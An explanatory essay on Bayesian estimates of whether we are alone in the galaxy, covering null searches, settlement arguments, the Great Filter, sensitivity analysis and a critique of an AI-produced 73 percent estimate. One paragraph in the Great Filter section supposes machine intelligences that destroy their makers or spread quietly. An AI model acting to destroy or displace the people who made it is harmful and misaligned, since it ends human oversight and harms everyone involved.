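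These are values of s in Bayes' rule. Someone who initially considered this example and an empty neighbourhood equally likely would lower the probability of the example to about 43 percent after 65 years of silence. That drop is too large because the model assumes that people would notice every signal that arrives within range. If they would notice one in ten, s would be about 2 percent and the probability would stay above 49 percent.

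The answer also depends heavily on how often civilizations die out. In the example, an intelligent species has a 10 percent chance of dying out before it starts transmitting, and transmission ends in the species' extinction 10 percent of the time. Lowering both figures to 1 percent raises Spahn and Teufl's upper bound on the chance of contact from 27 percent to 100 percent. Silence would then be evidence against that combination of inputs, not against civilizations in general.

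### Updating the simulation

Sandberg and colleagues applied several kinds of null result to their prior for N, which gave a 52 percent chance that N is below one. For a sample of K stars, the likelihood of finding nobody is

(1 − N/N_stars)ᴷ,

where N_stars is the number of stars in the galaxy. For a search that would have found anyone within a distance d, it is e⁻ˣ, where x is the number of civilizations expected within that distance. (The paper prints 1 − e⁻ˣ, which is the chance of at least one. N falls in the published results, so the team must have calculated with the correct version.)

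| What has been observed | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ | Mean N | Median f_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% | 27 million | 0.64 |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 2.5 million | 0.09 |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% | 78,000 | 0.000003 |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 19 million | 4×10⁻¹⁹ |
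| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 0.07 | 3×10⁻³⁸ |

The last row depends on a separate argument about whether civilizations spread between the stars. The row on other galaxies is based on an assumed 50 percent chance that harnessing a whole galaxy is possible and, if it is, a 1 percent chance that a given civilization succeeds.

Searches of nearby stars that find nothing change the mean of N much more than the chance that we are alone. Finding nobody within 59 light-years cuts the mean by a factor of about 350, because most of it came from scenarios in which our galaxy is very crowded. Those scenarios were improbable to begin with, so removing them raises the chance that N is below one by only five percentage points.

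In the same row, the median of f_l falls from 0.64 to three in a million. This drop is mostly due to the two-peaked shape of the prior, not a discovery about the origin of life. The median was at the edge of the gap between the peaks, so shifting a few percent of the probability moved it across several powers of ten.

The 59 light-year figure is optimistic. It is an estimate of how far away a telescope could detect humanity's typical present-day radio emissions, but Sandberg and colleagues note that surveys of the whole sky may be much less sensitive. Nobody has searched every star within that distance well enough to rule out a civilization like ours.

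The spreadsheet described earlier can reproduce the first update. With N in column I, entering `=EXP(-1000*I1/3E11)` in K1 and copying it down gives the likelihood, for each N, of finding nothing at 1,000 stars in a galaxy of 300 billion. The updated chance that N is below one is `=SUMPRODUCT((I1:I10000<1)*K1:K10000)/SUM(K1:K10000)`, which should come to about 53 percent.

### Failing to notice

Sandberg and colleagues distinguish mistakes that affect each observation separately from mistakes that affect all of them. More data can overcome separate mistakes. For example, suppose 1 percent of stars have a civilization. If a search never misses one, the chance of finding none at 1,000 stars is about 0.00004. If it misses half of the civilizations at random, the chance rises to 0.007, but searching another 1,000 stars brings it back to about 0.00004.

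More data cannot overcome a mistake that applies everywhere, such as looking for radio signals when nobody uses radio. If the chance of such a failure is p, the likelihood of silence becomes

p + (1 − p) × (likelihood if the search works).

If p is 10 percent, silence can lower the odds that civilizations exist by at most a factor of ten, however many stars astronomers examine.

The posterior is then a weighted average of the original prior and the posterior from a search known to work. The weight on the prior is usually more than p, the initial probability that the search doesn't work, because silence is also evidence that the search is failing. For example, if the odds that civilizations exist are even and a working search would be certain to find them, silence raises the chance that the search doesn't work from 10 to 18 percent. The chance that civilizations exist falls to 9 percent, whereas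 it would fall to zero if the search were known to work. An analyst who doubts that anyone knows what alien technology looks like should quantify that doubt before using any of the limits above.

### What future surveys could show

Astronomers hope to examine the atmospheres of dozens of rocky planets for gases produced by life. In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) calculate what we could infer if no planet showed such a sign. If every observation were certain, finding no sign on about 40 planets would imply with 99.9 percent confidence that fewer than 20 percent of such planets have it. With about 80 planets, that limit would fall to 10 percent. They conclude that 20 to 50 planets are enough to make the result fairly independent of the prior.

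That independence applies only to the upper limit. After a survey finds the sign on none of 50 planets, the probability that fewer than one planet in a million has it is 0.005 percent under a uniform prior and 60 percent under a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹² to 1. Such a survey could show that life with detectable gases is not common, but not whether it is somewhat rare or almost nonexistent.

Doubts about the sample weaken even the upper limit. Angerhausen and colleagues reduce each planet's weight by the chance that it doesn't belong in the survey, perhaps because astronomers have mistaken a small gas planet for a rocky one. If that chance is 20 percent for each planet, 40 planets count as 32.

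A positive result may come from a confounder, a source other than life. When researchers proposed the gas phosphine as a sign of life in 2020, they knew of no other source of it on rocky planets. After astronomers reported it on Venus, other researchers suggested several nonliving sources, including volcanoes. Given such surprises, Kipping asks whether NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory could ever produce strong evidence of life from about 25 planets.

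With uniform priors on both the prevalence of life and the confounder rate, the answer is no. The most favourable outcome is that all n planets show the sign, and the Bayes factor in favour of life is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1).

For 25 planets this is only 3.9. It reaches ten, the usual threshold for strong evidence, only at the 12,366 planets mentioned earlier. A natural process that occurs on every planet would explain the result almost as well as life. A better telescope would not help, since the calculation already assumes a perfect one.

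The survey would be much more informative if the confounder rate were known. Using a Jeffreys prior for life, Kipping finds that 25 planets could then provide strong evidence if the rate was no higher than 87 percent. But he warns that an upper limit on an unknown rate is hard to justify, and that the result can depend heavily on the limit chosen.

Confounders don't affect a completely blank survey in the same way, because a blank planet has neither life's version of the sign nor a natural one. The choice of prior matters instead. Twenty-five blank planets favour the hypothesis that no planets have life's version of the sign by a factor of 26 over a uniform prior on its prevalence, 8.9 over a Jeffreys prior, and only 1.2 over a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹² to 1. The last factor is small because most of that prior is on prevalences so low that a blank survey was likely anyway.

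Kipping's remedy is to divide the planets into two groups, choosing them so that life should be more common in one group but the confounder equally common in both. A natural process would then produce the sign at the same rate in both groups, so a large difference would point to life. Suppose each group has 12 planets, and the confounder rate and the prevalence of life in each group have separate uniform priors. The Bayes factor in favour of life is about 27 if ten planets in one group and two in the other show the sign, but less than four if the counts are nine and three.

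In Kipping's calculations, 24 percent of the possible outcomes of a 24-planet survey would give strong evidence of life, and at least half would in a survey of 76 or more planets. Suitable groups of planets to compare are hard to find. For example, planets inside and outside the habitable zone should differ in their chances of life, but they also differ in temperature and starlight, which could change how often chemistry without life produces the same gases as life.

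## Updating on the absence of visitors and settlers

A radio search can only find civilizations that are transmitting. The absence of settlers on Earth is potentially much stronger evidence, because it bears on every civilization that has ever arisen in the Milky Way. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, used the name "Fact A" for the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He argued that if there were other civilizations in the galaxy, some would have developed space travel and spread from star to star, as humans spread over the Earth, and they would be here.

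Hart imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, whose colonies would then send out their own. At a tenth of light speed, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each colony paused for as long as a voyage takes. He calculated that a fusion-powered ship could reach this speed and stop again if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel.

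Frank Tipler extended the argument to probes that would build copies of themselves at each star they reached. According to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*, he estimated that they could explore the galaxy in about 300 million years, which is 3 percent of its age.

Much slower travel would also be fast enough. The first three rows of the table come from Prantzos, who found that each new colony would need to launch only one or two ships to keep the frontier moving. The last row comes from *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019), which assumes ships no faster than today's interplanetary probes and relies on the motion of the stars to bring new destinations within range.

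| Speed | Time to settle the galaxy | Share of the galaxy's age |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 400,000 years | 0.004% |
| 1% of light speed | 4 million years | 0.04% |
| 0.1% of light speed | 40 million years | 0.4% |
| 30 km per second (0.01% of light speed) | Up to about 1 billion years | Up to about 10% |

Hart argued that settlers could still be on their way only if they had set out within about the past two million years. The galaxy is about 5,000 times older than that, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first two spacefaring species had appeared so close together in time.

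### How much the absence counts

The settlement update by Sandberg and colleagues, which raised the chance that N is below one from 52 to 99.6 percent, is so strong because it covers the galaxy's whole history. N/L is the number of detectable civilizations that arise each year. If every one of them settles the galaxy permanently, and crossing times are short, the chance that none has reached us is about

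e^(−(N/L) × 10 billion years).

This is tiny unless the galaxy has produced hardly any civilizations in its whole history. (The paper prints a longer formula that never falls below two-thirds. It could raise the 52 percent to 62 percent at most, so the published figure must have come from something closer to the one above.)

Few people would assume that every civilization expands. If only a fraction g does, the exponent is multiplied by g. In the spreadsheet described earlier, `=EXP(-0.000001*1E10*I1/H1)` gives the likelihood when g is one in a million. The table shows approximate results for several values of g.

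| Share of civilizations that expand | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 66% |
| None | 52% |

The conclusion holds even when g is very small because the prior has two peaks. If life begins on nearly every habitable planet, the model typically produces about 30 million detectable civilizations over the galaxy's history, so at least one would probably have filled the galaxy even if each had only a one in a million chance of expanding.

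However, the table assumes that each civilization expands or stays at home independently of the others. Travel between stars might be impossible for everyone, perhaps because no machine can survive the journey. A 10 percent chance of such an obstacle lowers the result to about 90 percent, the same as knowing that only one civilization in a million expands. A 50 percent chance lowers it to about 67 percent.

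### Would they all stay at home?

Many replies to Hart explain the absence of visitors by what extraterrestrials want. Extraterrestrials might prefer contemplation to exploration, or keep the Earth as a nature reserve. Hart objected that any such explanation has to hold for every species at every stage of its history. The inhabitants of one planet might have had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later could have felt differently.

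The more civilizations there have been, the less likely it is that all of them stayed at home. If there have been ten and each had a 90 percent chance of never expanding, the chance that none expanded is 35 percent. If there have been 10,000 and each had a 99 percent chance, it is about 2×10⁻⁴⁴. Prantzos therefore accepts explanations based on motives when civilizations are few but not when there are more than about 100, a threshold he admits is arbitrary. Jason Wright and colleagues named the mistake of assuming that all civilizations behave alike the "monocultural fallacy". This objection does not apply to explanations based on a physical obstacle, which would stop even civilizations that had nothing in common.

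Carl Sagan and William Newman made the best-known reply to Tipler in the early 1980s. They argued, according to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, that a long-lived civilization must keep its population growth low, and that settlement driven by such growth could take longer than the age of the galaxy. They also expected any civilization to stop colonizing eventually. They calculated that if it stopped within three million years, we should not expect it to have reached Earth. Wright's team answered that population pressure poorly explains even most human migrations, and that sending people to other stars would hardly relieve overcrowding.

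Sagan and Newman thought that nobody would build self-reproducing probes, because the probes would be dangerous and impossible to control, but it would take only one reckless civilization to build them. They also suggested that some civilizations might build other machines to hunt the probes down. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) cites a later study in which such predators did little to reduce the number of probes. The economist Robin Hanson makes a simpler objection in *The Great Filter* (1998): machines sent to destroy life would do better if they also colonized the systems they visited, so they would be settlers themselves.

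### Patchy settlement

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues avoid guessing at motives. They accept that settlers could cross the galaxy quickly, but they assume that settlements eventually die out and that only some star systems are suitable. In the long run, new settlements balance the ones that fail, and the share of suitable systems occupied is

1 − (time a settlement takes to found another) / (time a settlement lasts).

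If settlements last a million years and each takes 900,000 years to found another, only 10 percent of suitable systems are occupied at any time. Settlers could then have spread across the whole galaxy and still be absent from Earth today. A colony here that lasted 10,000 years and vanished four billion years ago would almost certainly have left nothing for geologists to find.

In one of their examples, where 3 percent of systems are suitable for settlement and settlements last a million years, Earth has about a 10 percent chance of having gone unvisited for the past million years. In one of their simulations, where settlers survived only in a few isolated clusters, the chance was 89 percent.

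These results refute Hart's claim that Fact A leaves only one explanation, but they depend on the period considered. If visits are independent, a 10 percent chance of no visit in one million years becomes one in ten billion over ten million years. The share of suitable systems that are occupied is also low only when settlements last barely long enough to replace themselves. If they last ten times that long, 90 percent are occupied. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues expect real settlements to vary and the fastest-expanding ones to dominate. Kipping points out that machines may also have fewer requirements than living settlers for where they stop.

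*Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) proposes that settlers might occupy only small stars and so pass the Sun by. This would explain why they are not here only if no group of settlers ever settled around a larger star.

### Deliberate concealment

Crawford considers the "zoo hypothesis", that extraterrestrials are hiding from us, the most plausible way to reconcile a crowded galaxy with the lack of evidence. But he sees no reason why several independent civilizations would all obey a rule to stay hidden, and concludes that technological species have probably been rare. Hanson adds that guarding a reserve against poachers would take a lot of resources. He also finds it hard to believe that our galaxy is a reserve while neighbouring galaxies have been rebuilt, since they all look much the same.

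The zoo hypothesis, that alien civilizations are deliberately hiding from us, is hard to test because it predicts no evidence, but Crawford describes a possible test. Spacefaring species would produce a lot of debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Even careful civilizations might be unable to stop these specks drifting into the Solar System, so grains of strange alloys in lunar soil could reveal these civilizations even if they had hidden everything else.

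### From one galaxy to the universe

Agents that could fill a galaxy might spread to others. Kipping calculates how rare such expansion must be, using a model with three parameters: the rate at which expansions start in each galaxy, how fast they spread, and the earliest time one could begin. He calls the expansions "infections" and assumes that no new observers arise in the regions they reach.

He considers a single galaxy and asks how it could have escaped. First, no expansion can have started there. If expansions start at a rate γ per galaxy per billion years, the expected number of local starts over T billion years is γT. Second, none can have arrived from elsewhere. For each past moment, Kipping works out the volume of space from which a wave starting then would have reached the galaxy by now, allowing for the expansion of the universe. He multiplies this volume by the density of galaxies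 and by γ, then adds up the results for all the moments since expansions became possible. If X is the total expected number of local starts and arrivals, the fraction of galaxies filled is

1 − e^(−X).

Half of all galaxies are filled when X is 0.69. For waves that travel at a tenth of light speed and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, this requires a γ of 1.1×10⁻⁷ per galaxy per billion years. Over the 9.3 billion years since then, about one galaxy in a million would have started an expansion. This figure is the share of galaxies that have ever started one, although the paper's abstract calls it a rate. So few expansions could fill half of all galaxies because each of the earliest waves would by now have swept through roughly three million galaxies.

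The 4.5 billion years is the time Earth took to produce a technological species. Kipping's more cautious start date adds 2.8 billion years for the first rocky planets to form, which makes the threshold one galaxy in 240,000. With the earlier start and a wave moving near light speed, the threshold falls to one in a billion, because a wave ten times as fast covers a thousand times the volume. Kipping told Williams (2026), in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, that he had expected cosmic expansion to protect most galaxies by acting "almost like a friction".

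If settlers had filled half the galaxies in the universe, finding ours untouched would not be surprising, because we could live in the other half. If expansions began ten times as often, only one galaxy in 1,000 would remain untouched. At first sight, then, our untouched galaxy is strong evidence that expansions are rarer than that.

The selection effect complicates this inference. If settlers prevent new species from arising, then every species like ours is in an untouched place, however few remain. Kipping concedes that under self-sampling, we can infer little from our existence in such a place about how much of the universe is full. The same objection applies to the 99.6 percent figure, because the calculation assumes we might have failed to observe an unsettled Earth.

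Self-indication, which weights each case by the number of observers in untouched galaxies, gives a different answer. If observers and expansions become more common together, that number is proportional to X × e^(−X), which is highest when X is 1 and 63 percent of the universe is full. That case gets nearly 400,000 times as much weight as one in which expansions are a million times rarer. Under either rule, therefore, an analyst can't infer from Fact A alone that the universe is empty.

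The rest of the sky is also evidence, because it did not have to be empty for us to exist. If a wave of settlement visibly changed the places it filled, observers in a static universe could see it coming for 90 percent of the time it took to reach them if it moved at a tenth of light speed, but for only 10 percent if it moved at nine-tenths of light speed. The undisturbed appearance of distant galaxies is therefore good evidence against slow, conspicuous expansions but weak evidence against fast ones.

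### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate how much of the universe civilizations have filled. They model "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only when they meet one another.

This model also has three parameters. The first is the number of hard steps in evolution, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from Earth's history at about six. The second is how often grabby civilizations arise. They estimate this by assuming that humans might become one, so our date is a typical starting date. The third is the speed of expansion, which must be a large fraction of light speed because we see no regions occupied by these civilizations in the sky.

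"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" concludes that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

Hanson and colleagues argue for the model because it explains why we appeared so early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, and life is more likely to complete the hard steps on planets that last longer. They calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would explain our early appearance because they would leave no room for others to arise later.

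The puzzle disappears if planets around small stars are rarely habitable, or if Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps. The 40 to 50 percent figure is also conditional on grabby civilizations existing. The method uses our date to estimate how common they are, so it can't show that they exist. Kipping assumes less about evolution, but he derives only a threshold.

The model is discouraging for radio searches. Hanson and colleagues count the Milky Way as about 1,000 average galaxies, so there would be one grabby civilization for every 100 to 30,000 galaxies the size of ours. If a large share of quiet civilizations turned grabby, quiet ones would be rare too. For even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy, the chance that a quiet civilization turns grabby must be below about one in 10,000. For one to be active now, that chance must be below about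 one in ten million, even if quiet civilizations last a million years on average.

### The Great Filter

In a 1998 essay, Hanson considers what the absence of expanders means for our own future. He lists nine stages from dead matter to expansion through space: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and the expansion itself. Apparently none of the billion trillion stars whose past we can see has led to the last stage, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls the combined obstacle the Great Filter.

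We have already been lucky if the improbable step is behind us, but if it lies ahead, almost every species that reaches our stage fails to expand, and we probably will too. Hanson therefore thinks it would be bad news to discover that life evolves easily.

How much the empty sky should worry us depends on how easy we thought the earlier steps toward civilization were. Suppose those steps are equally likely to be easy or almost impossible, and there is a separate 10 percent chance that some disaster stops nearly every civilization at our stage. The empty sky rules out the combination of easy steps and no disaster, which had a probability of 45 percent. Disaster accounts for 10 of the remaining 55 percentage points, so its probability rises to 18 percent. If we had been 99 percent sure that the earlier steps were easy, it would rise to 92 percent.

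Sandberg and colleagues are close to the first case because they are far more uncertain about the origin of life than about any later step. Their settlement update lowers the median of f_l by a factor of about 10³⁷ but leaves the median lifetime of a civilization at about a million years. They conclude that the rare step is probably in the past and that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out. Their conclusion would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if f_c turned out to be as uncertain as the origin of life.

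In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) test Hanson's claim that finding life would be bad news. They use three probabilities: r that a planet develops simple life, s that simple life leads to a species like ours, and q that such a species becomes visible across the universe. With N planets, the likelihood of seeing nobody is (1 − rsq)ᴺ.

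With independent priors, whether uniform or log-uniform, finding simple life elsewhere lowers the expected value of q, though the size of the drop varies greatly. With 10²² planets and log-uniform priors that go down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, finding microbes lowers the expected q only from 0.0042 to 0.0035, because s could still be tiny. Finding another species at our level would lower it to about 7×10⁻²².

The effect reverses if the three probabilities are always equal, as they might roughly be if some universes favour complexity at every level and others don't. Finding simple life then raises our estimates of all three. But with the same number of planets, the expected q rises only from about two in ten billion to two in 100 million, so our prospects remain bleak. Verendel and Häggström consider this prior too extreme, but use it to show that the direction of the update depends on how we assume the steps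 are related.

They also leave out our own existence as evidence. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is a reason to think the earlier steps are easy, which makes a filter ahead of us more likely.

Artificial intelligence is a poor candidate for that filter if it replaces its makers and then expands. Hanson includes self-reproducing machine intelligences among the likely colonists, and they would be as conspicuous as any others. Machines could explain the silence only if, in almost every case, they destroyed their makers and then stayed at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues instead that machine industry could spread with little outward sign. If so, the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence that nothing is expanding.

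### Is nobody here?

All these arguments take Fact A for granted. Hart dismissed the idea that unidentified flying objects (UFOs) are alien craft because very few astronomers believe it, which is a weak argument. Crawford gives three reasons for rejecting the idea. Nothing logically connects an unexplained sight with extraterrestrials, there is no persuasive evidence that any report involves them, and if they were here now, the galaxy would have to be full of them, but there is no other sign that it is. He still thinks the reports deserve study.

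An unexplained report is evidence of visitors only if such reports are more likely when there are visitors. Suppose investigators receive 10,000 reports, and 5 percent would go unexplained even without aliens because the details are too poor. They should expect about 500 unexplained cases, with a standard deviation of about 22. If alien craft caused another 20, the total would still look ordinary. In practice nobody knows the 5 percent rate in advance either, so counting unexplained cases reveals very little about whether there are visitors.

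A single well-documented case could be stronger evidence, but its effect depends on the prior. An analyst might give a 10 percent chance that the galaxy has other spacefarers, a 1 percent chance that, if so, they would reach Earth without openly settling it, and a 10 percent chance that they would then let people glimpse them. Multiplying these gives a prior of one in 10,000. A case that was 100 times as likely with visitors as without them would raise that prior to only about 1 percent, but would raise a prior of 10 percent to about 92 percent.

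## Testing how far the answer depends on the inputs, and stating it

An estimate built from guesses may depend far more on one guess than on the others, and its author may not know which. Sensitivity analysis identifies that guess by changing the inputs and recording how much the result changes. Five tests are worth running: moving one input across its range, changing the family of the prior, calculating each factor's share of the uncertainty, looking for the smallest change that reverses the conclusion, and switching the rule for reasoning from our own existence. The Drake model of Sandberg and colleagues, which has a very wide prior for the origin of life, is good for practising these tests. Before any search results are included, it gives a 52 percent chance that N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, is below one.

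### Moving one input at a time

For the first test, the analyst fixes one factor at the bottom of its range, leaves the others uncertain and records the answer, then repeats this with the factor at the top. In the spreadsheet described earlier, replacing the formula in column H with 100 fixes L at its lowest value. The middle columns of the table give the chance that N is below one in each case. The last column is for the third test.

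| Factor | Fixed at its lowest value | Fixed at its highest value | Share of the variance in log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| R∗ | 57% | 48% | 0.04% |
| f_p | 55% | 50% | 0.01% |
| n_e | 55% | 50% | 0.01% |
| f_l | 100% | 10% | 99.2% |
| f_i | 61% | 46% | 0.09% |
| f_c | 57% | 48% | 0.04% |
| L | 82% | 44% | 0.6% |

When inputs are varied one at a time, only f_l and L change the answer by more than 15 percentage points, but this test can miss the effects of combinations. If life begins on every habitable planet, the chance that N is below one is 65 percent when civilizations last 100 years and zero when they last ten billion. L therefore matters much more once f_l is settled, so anyone already sure that life starts easily has good reason to focus on L.

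The second test keeps the range of a prior and changes its shape. Sandberg and colleagues used a bell curve for the logarithm of λVt, the expected number of origins of life per planet. Replacing it with a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ gives 53 percent, practically the same answer. A log-uniform prior from 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 1 also covers 200 powers of ten but gives 98 percent, so the answer here depends far more on where the range lies than on the prior's shape.

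In most sciences, an analyst can hope that independent evidence will support the chosen prior or that the data will overwhelm it. Verendel and Häggström point out that the Fermi paradox offers neither, and they call all conclusions from such posteriors "highly tentative".

### Shares of the variance

The third test splits the uncertainty among the factors. A factor's share is the expected fall in the variance of the result from fixing that factor, as *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains for models of biochemical reactions. The split is simple for log N because it is a sum of seven logarithms, whose variances add up when the factors are independent.

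A factor spread evenly over k powers of ten has a variance of k²/12. L covers eight powers of ten, so its variance is 64/12, or 5.3. The same formula gives 0.75 for f_i, 0.33 each for R∗ and f_c, and 0.08 each for f_p and n_e.

The fraction f_l needs a different calculation. It is about equal to λVt when λVt is small and about 1 when λVt is large, so its logarithm follows the lower half of the bell curve and stays at zero for the upper half. The variance of such a half-curve is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341, times the square of the standard deviation:

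0.341 × 50² = 852.

The total is 859, so f_l accounts for 99.2 percent of it. Entering `=VAR.S(LOG10(E1:E10000))/VAR.S(LOG10(I1:I10000))` in the spreadsheet should give about 0.99.

Variance can mislead when the question is whether anyone exists. Most of the variance of 852 reflects how far N lies below one, but whether N is 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻⁸⁰ makes no practical difference. That is why L accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance but can still move the answer from 44 to 82 percent. The method also assumes that the inputs are independent. *A galactic tug-of-war* (2025), which applies the method to the Milky Way's satellite galaxies, warns that it cannot recognize physically impossible combinations of inputs.

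### The smallest change that reverses the answer

In the fourth test, the analyst picks a conclusion and looks for the easiest way to overturn it. "We are probably alone in the galaxy" is easy to overturn, because the 52 percent behind it falls to 50 if the standard deviation of λVt shrinks from 50 to 29 powers of ten, or if its median rises by just under a thousandfold. Nobody knows either quantity nearly that well, so the model does not support the word "probably".

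Sandberg and colleagues mainly defend a weaker conclusion, that an empty galaxy should not astonish us. It depends much less on the inputs, because it holds even if life is certain on every habitable planet.

The fifth test changes the anthropic rule. The 52 percent estimate is based on the assumption that our existence is uninformative. Excluding cases in which even one civilization in the observable universe would be unlikely lowers the estimate to about 23 percent. Weighting each draw in proportion to N, as self-indication requires, lowers it to less than one in 50 million. No single change to any other input, except f_l, has an effect close to this.

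### A rerun with different figures

Recalculating a published result is also a test. Baak and Snoek's rerun appears to use the same inputs as the original, but it gave 48 percent for the galaxy and 26 percent for the observable universe, where the original gave 52 and 38. They say this reproduces the original "reasonably well". Random sampling could explain a difference of about one point, but not 12.

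They write the distribution of λVt as LogNormal(1, 50). In most statistical software, the second number is a standard deviation in natural logarithms, while Sandberg and colleagues meant 50 powers of ten. One power of ten is 2.303 natural-log units, so the software would have used

50 / 2.303 = 21.7 powers of ten.

The figure for the observable universe is easy to check by hand. At the middle of their ranges, the other factors multiply to about 10³·⁵, and the observable universe has about 10¹⁰·⁸ times as many stars as the galaxy. The expected number of civilizations is therefore below one when λVt is below about 10⁻¹⁴·³. With a standard deviation of 50, that point is 0.29 standard deviations below the median, and 39 percent of a bell curve lies below it. With a standard deviation of 21.7, it is 0.66 standard deviations below the median, and 25 percent of the curve lies below it, or 26 percent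 when the spread of the other factors is included.

The next table repeats the calculation for all four figures Baak and Snoek published. The last two rows apply their lower limit, which discards draws that make our existence too unlikely.

| Chance that the expected number is below one | Published rerun | Spread of 21.7 | Spread of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | 48% | 48% | 52% |
| Observable universe | 26% | 26% | 39% |
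| Galaxy, with the lower limit | 32% | 32% | 23% |
| Observable universe, with the lower limit | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

A spread of 21.7 reproduces all four figures. Baak and Snoek noticed the mismatch and attributed it in a footnote to a "remarkably flat" tail in the original distribution. A curve 2.3 times as wide would have a tail like that. A mix-up of units is very likely, though only their code could confirm it.

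The slip does not change whether their argument holds. With the intended spread, the chance that the expected number for the observable universe exceeds one would be 98.4 percent instead of 97.6 percent, because a wider curve puts less probability in the narrow gap between their lower limit and one. But the slip lowered the starting figure for an empty universe by about a third, and a reader who saw only the headline would not have found the error.

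### A 73 percent chance that we are alone

In October 2026, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, estimated a 73 percent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and that nobody is on the way from another galaxy. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, commissioned the work, which took about two days and was written up as *Where is everybody?* (2026). No person has checked the code or the numbers, so the 73 percent carries little weight. But the write-up is a good exercise because it reports the probabilities before and after taking the evidence into account.

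Claude simulated two million universes with randomly chosen inputs and grouped them by seven explanations of the silence. It then kept the universes that fitted four observations: the timing of life on Earth, no visible settlers, no galaxies whose starlight someone is harvesting, and 60 years of radio silence. The table merges the seven explanations into four.

| Explanation | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
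|---|---|---|
| Nobody else in the Milky Way, and nobody coming | 47% | 73% |
| Others have arisen but never kept spreading | 10% | 16% |
| Others have spread but are not here yet, or are here unnoticed | 7% | 11% |
| Others have settled the galaxy in plain sight | 36% | Under 1% |

The rise from 47 to 73 percent looks like evidence that we are alone. Yet the observations did little except eliminate the last row. That leaves 64 percent of the original probability, and dividing each surviving row by 64 gives the final column:

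47/64 = 73%, 10/64 = 16%, 7/64 = 11%.

Being alone was 4.7 times as probable as the second explanation before the evidence and 4.6 times afterwards, so the Bayes factor between them is close to one. The 36 percent that Claude first gave to obvious settlement also hardly affects the result. If it had been 5 percent or 80 percent, with the other explanations in the same proportions, the probability of being alone would still have been about 73 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the starting odds of 47 to 17 between being alone and the other two surviving explanations. Someone whose starting odds favored those two explanations 2.8 times as much as Claude's did would end at 50 percent.

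Claude also reran the analysis 400 times with its assumptions varied at random. The typical result was 56 percent, and 90 percent of the runs fell between 26 and 78 percent. The headline figure is near the top of that range, and the write-up includes this caveat. Using the assumptions behind other well-known views gave results from 13 to 94 percent.

The choice of anthropic rule changed the estimate more than any other single assumption. The 73 percent estimate does not use our existence as evidence. Self-sampling lowers it to 54 percent, and self-indication lowers it to below 1 percent.

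Some of the output also comes directly from the inputs. Claude gave a 15 percent chance to a barrier that stops every civilization from spreading, and assumed that without it, at least about one civilization in 100 million would achieve lasting expansion. As a result, most of the second explanation's probability in the model comes from the barrier, even though the evidence cannot distinguish a barrier from expansion that is merely very rare.

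### The chance that the model is wrong

Changing the inputs cannot reveal a mistake in the model itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that any calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall probability, making it about 1,000 times what the report calculated.

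Testing the inputs matters most when an estimate is extreme. Multiplying point estimates gave an expected 100 civilizations in a galaxy, which implies a 4×10⁻⁴⁴ chance that the galaxy is empty. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and a 10 percent chance that the galaxy is empty in that case, the overall chance that it is empty rises to 1 in 10,000.

The same correction applies to the 99.6 percent chance that N is below one, which Sandberg and colleagues reached from the absence of settlers. That figure falls to about 90 percent if there is a 10 percent chance that nobody can travel between the stars. The correction changes a moderate estimate very little. If the model behind the 52 percent figure had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the right answer in that case were 30 percent, the corrected figure would be about 50 percent.

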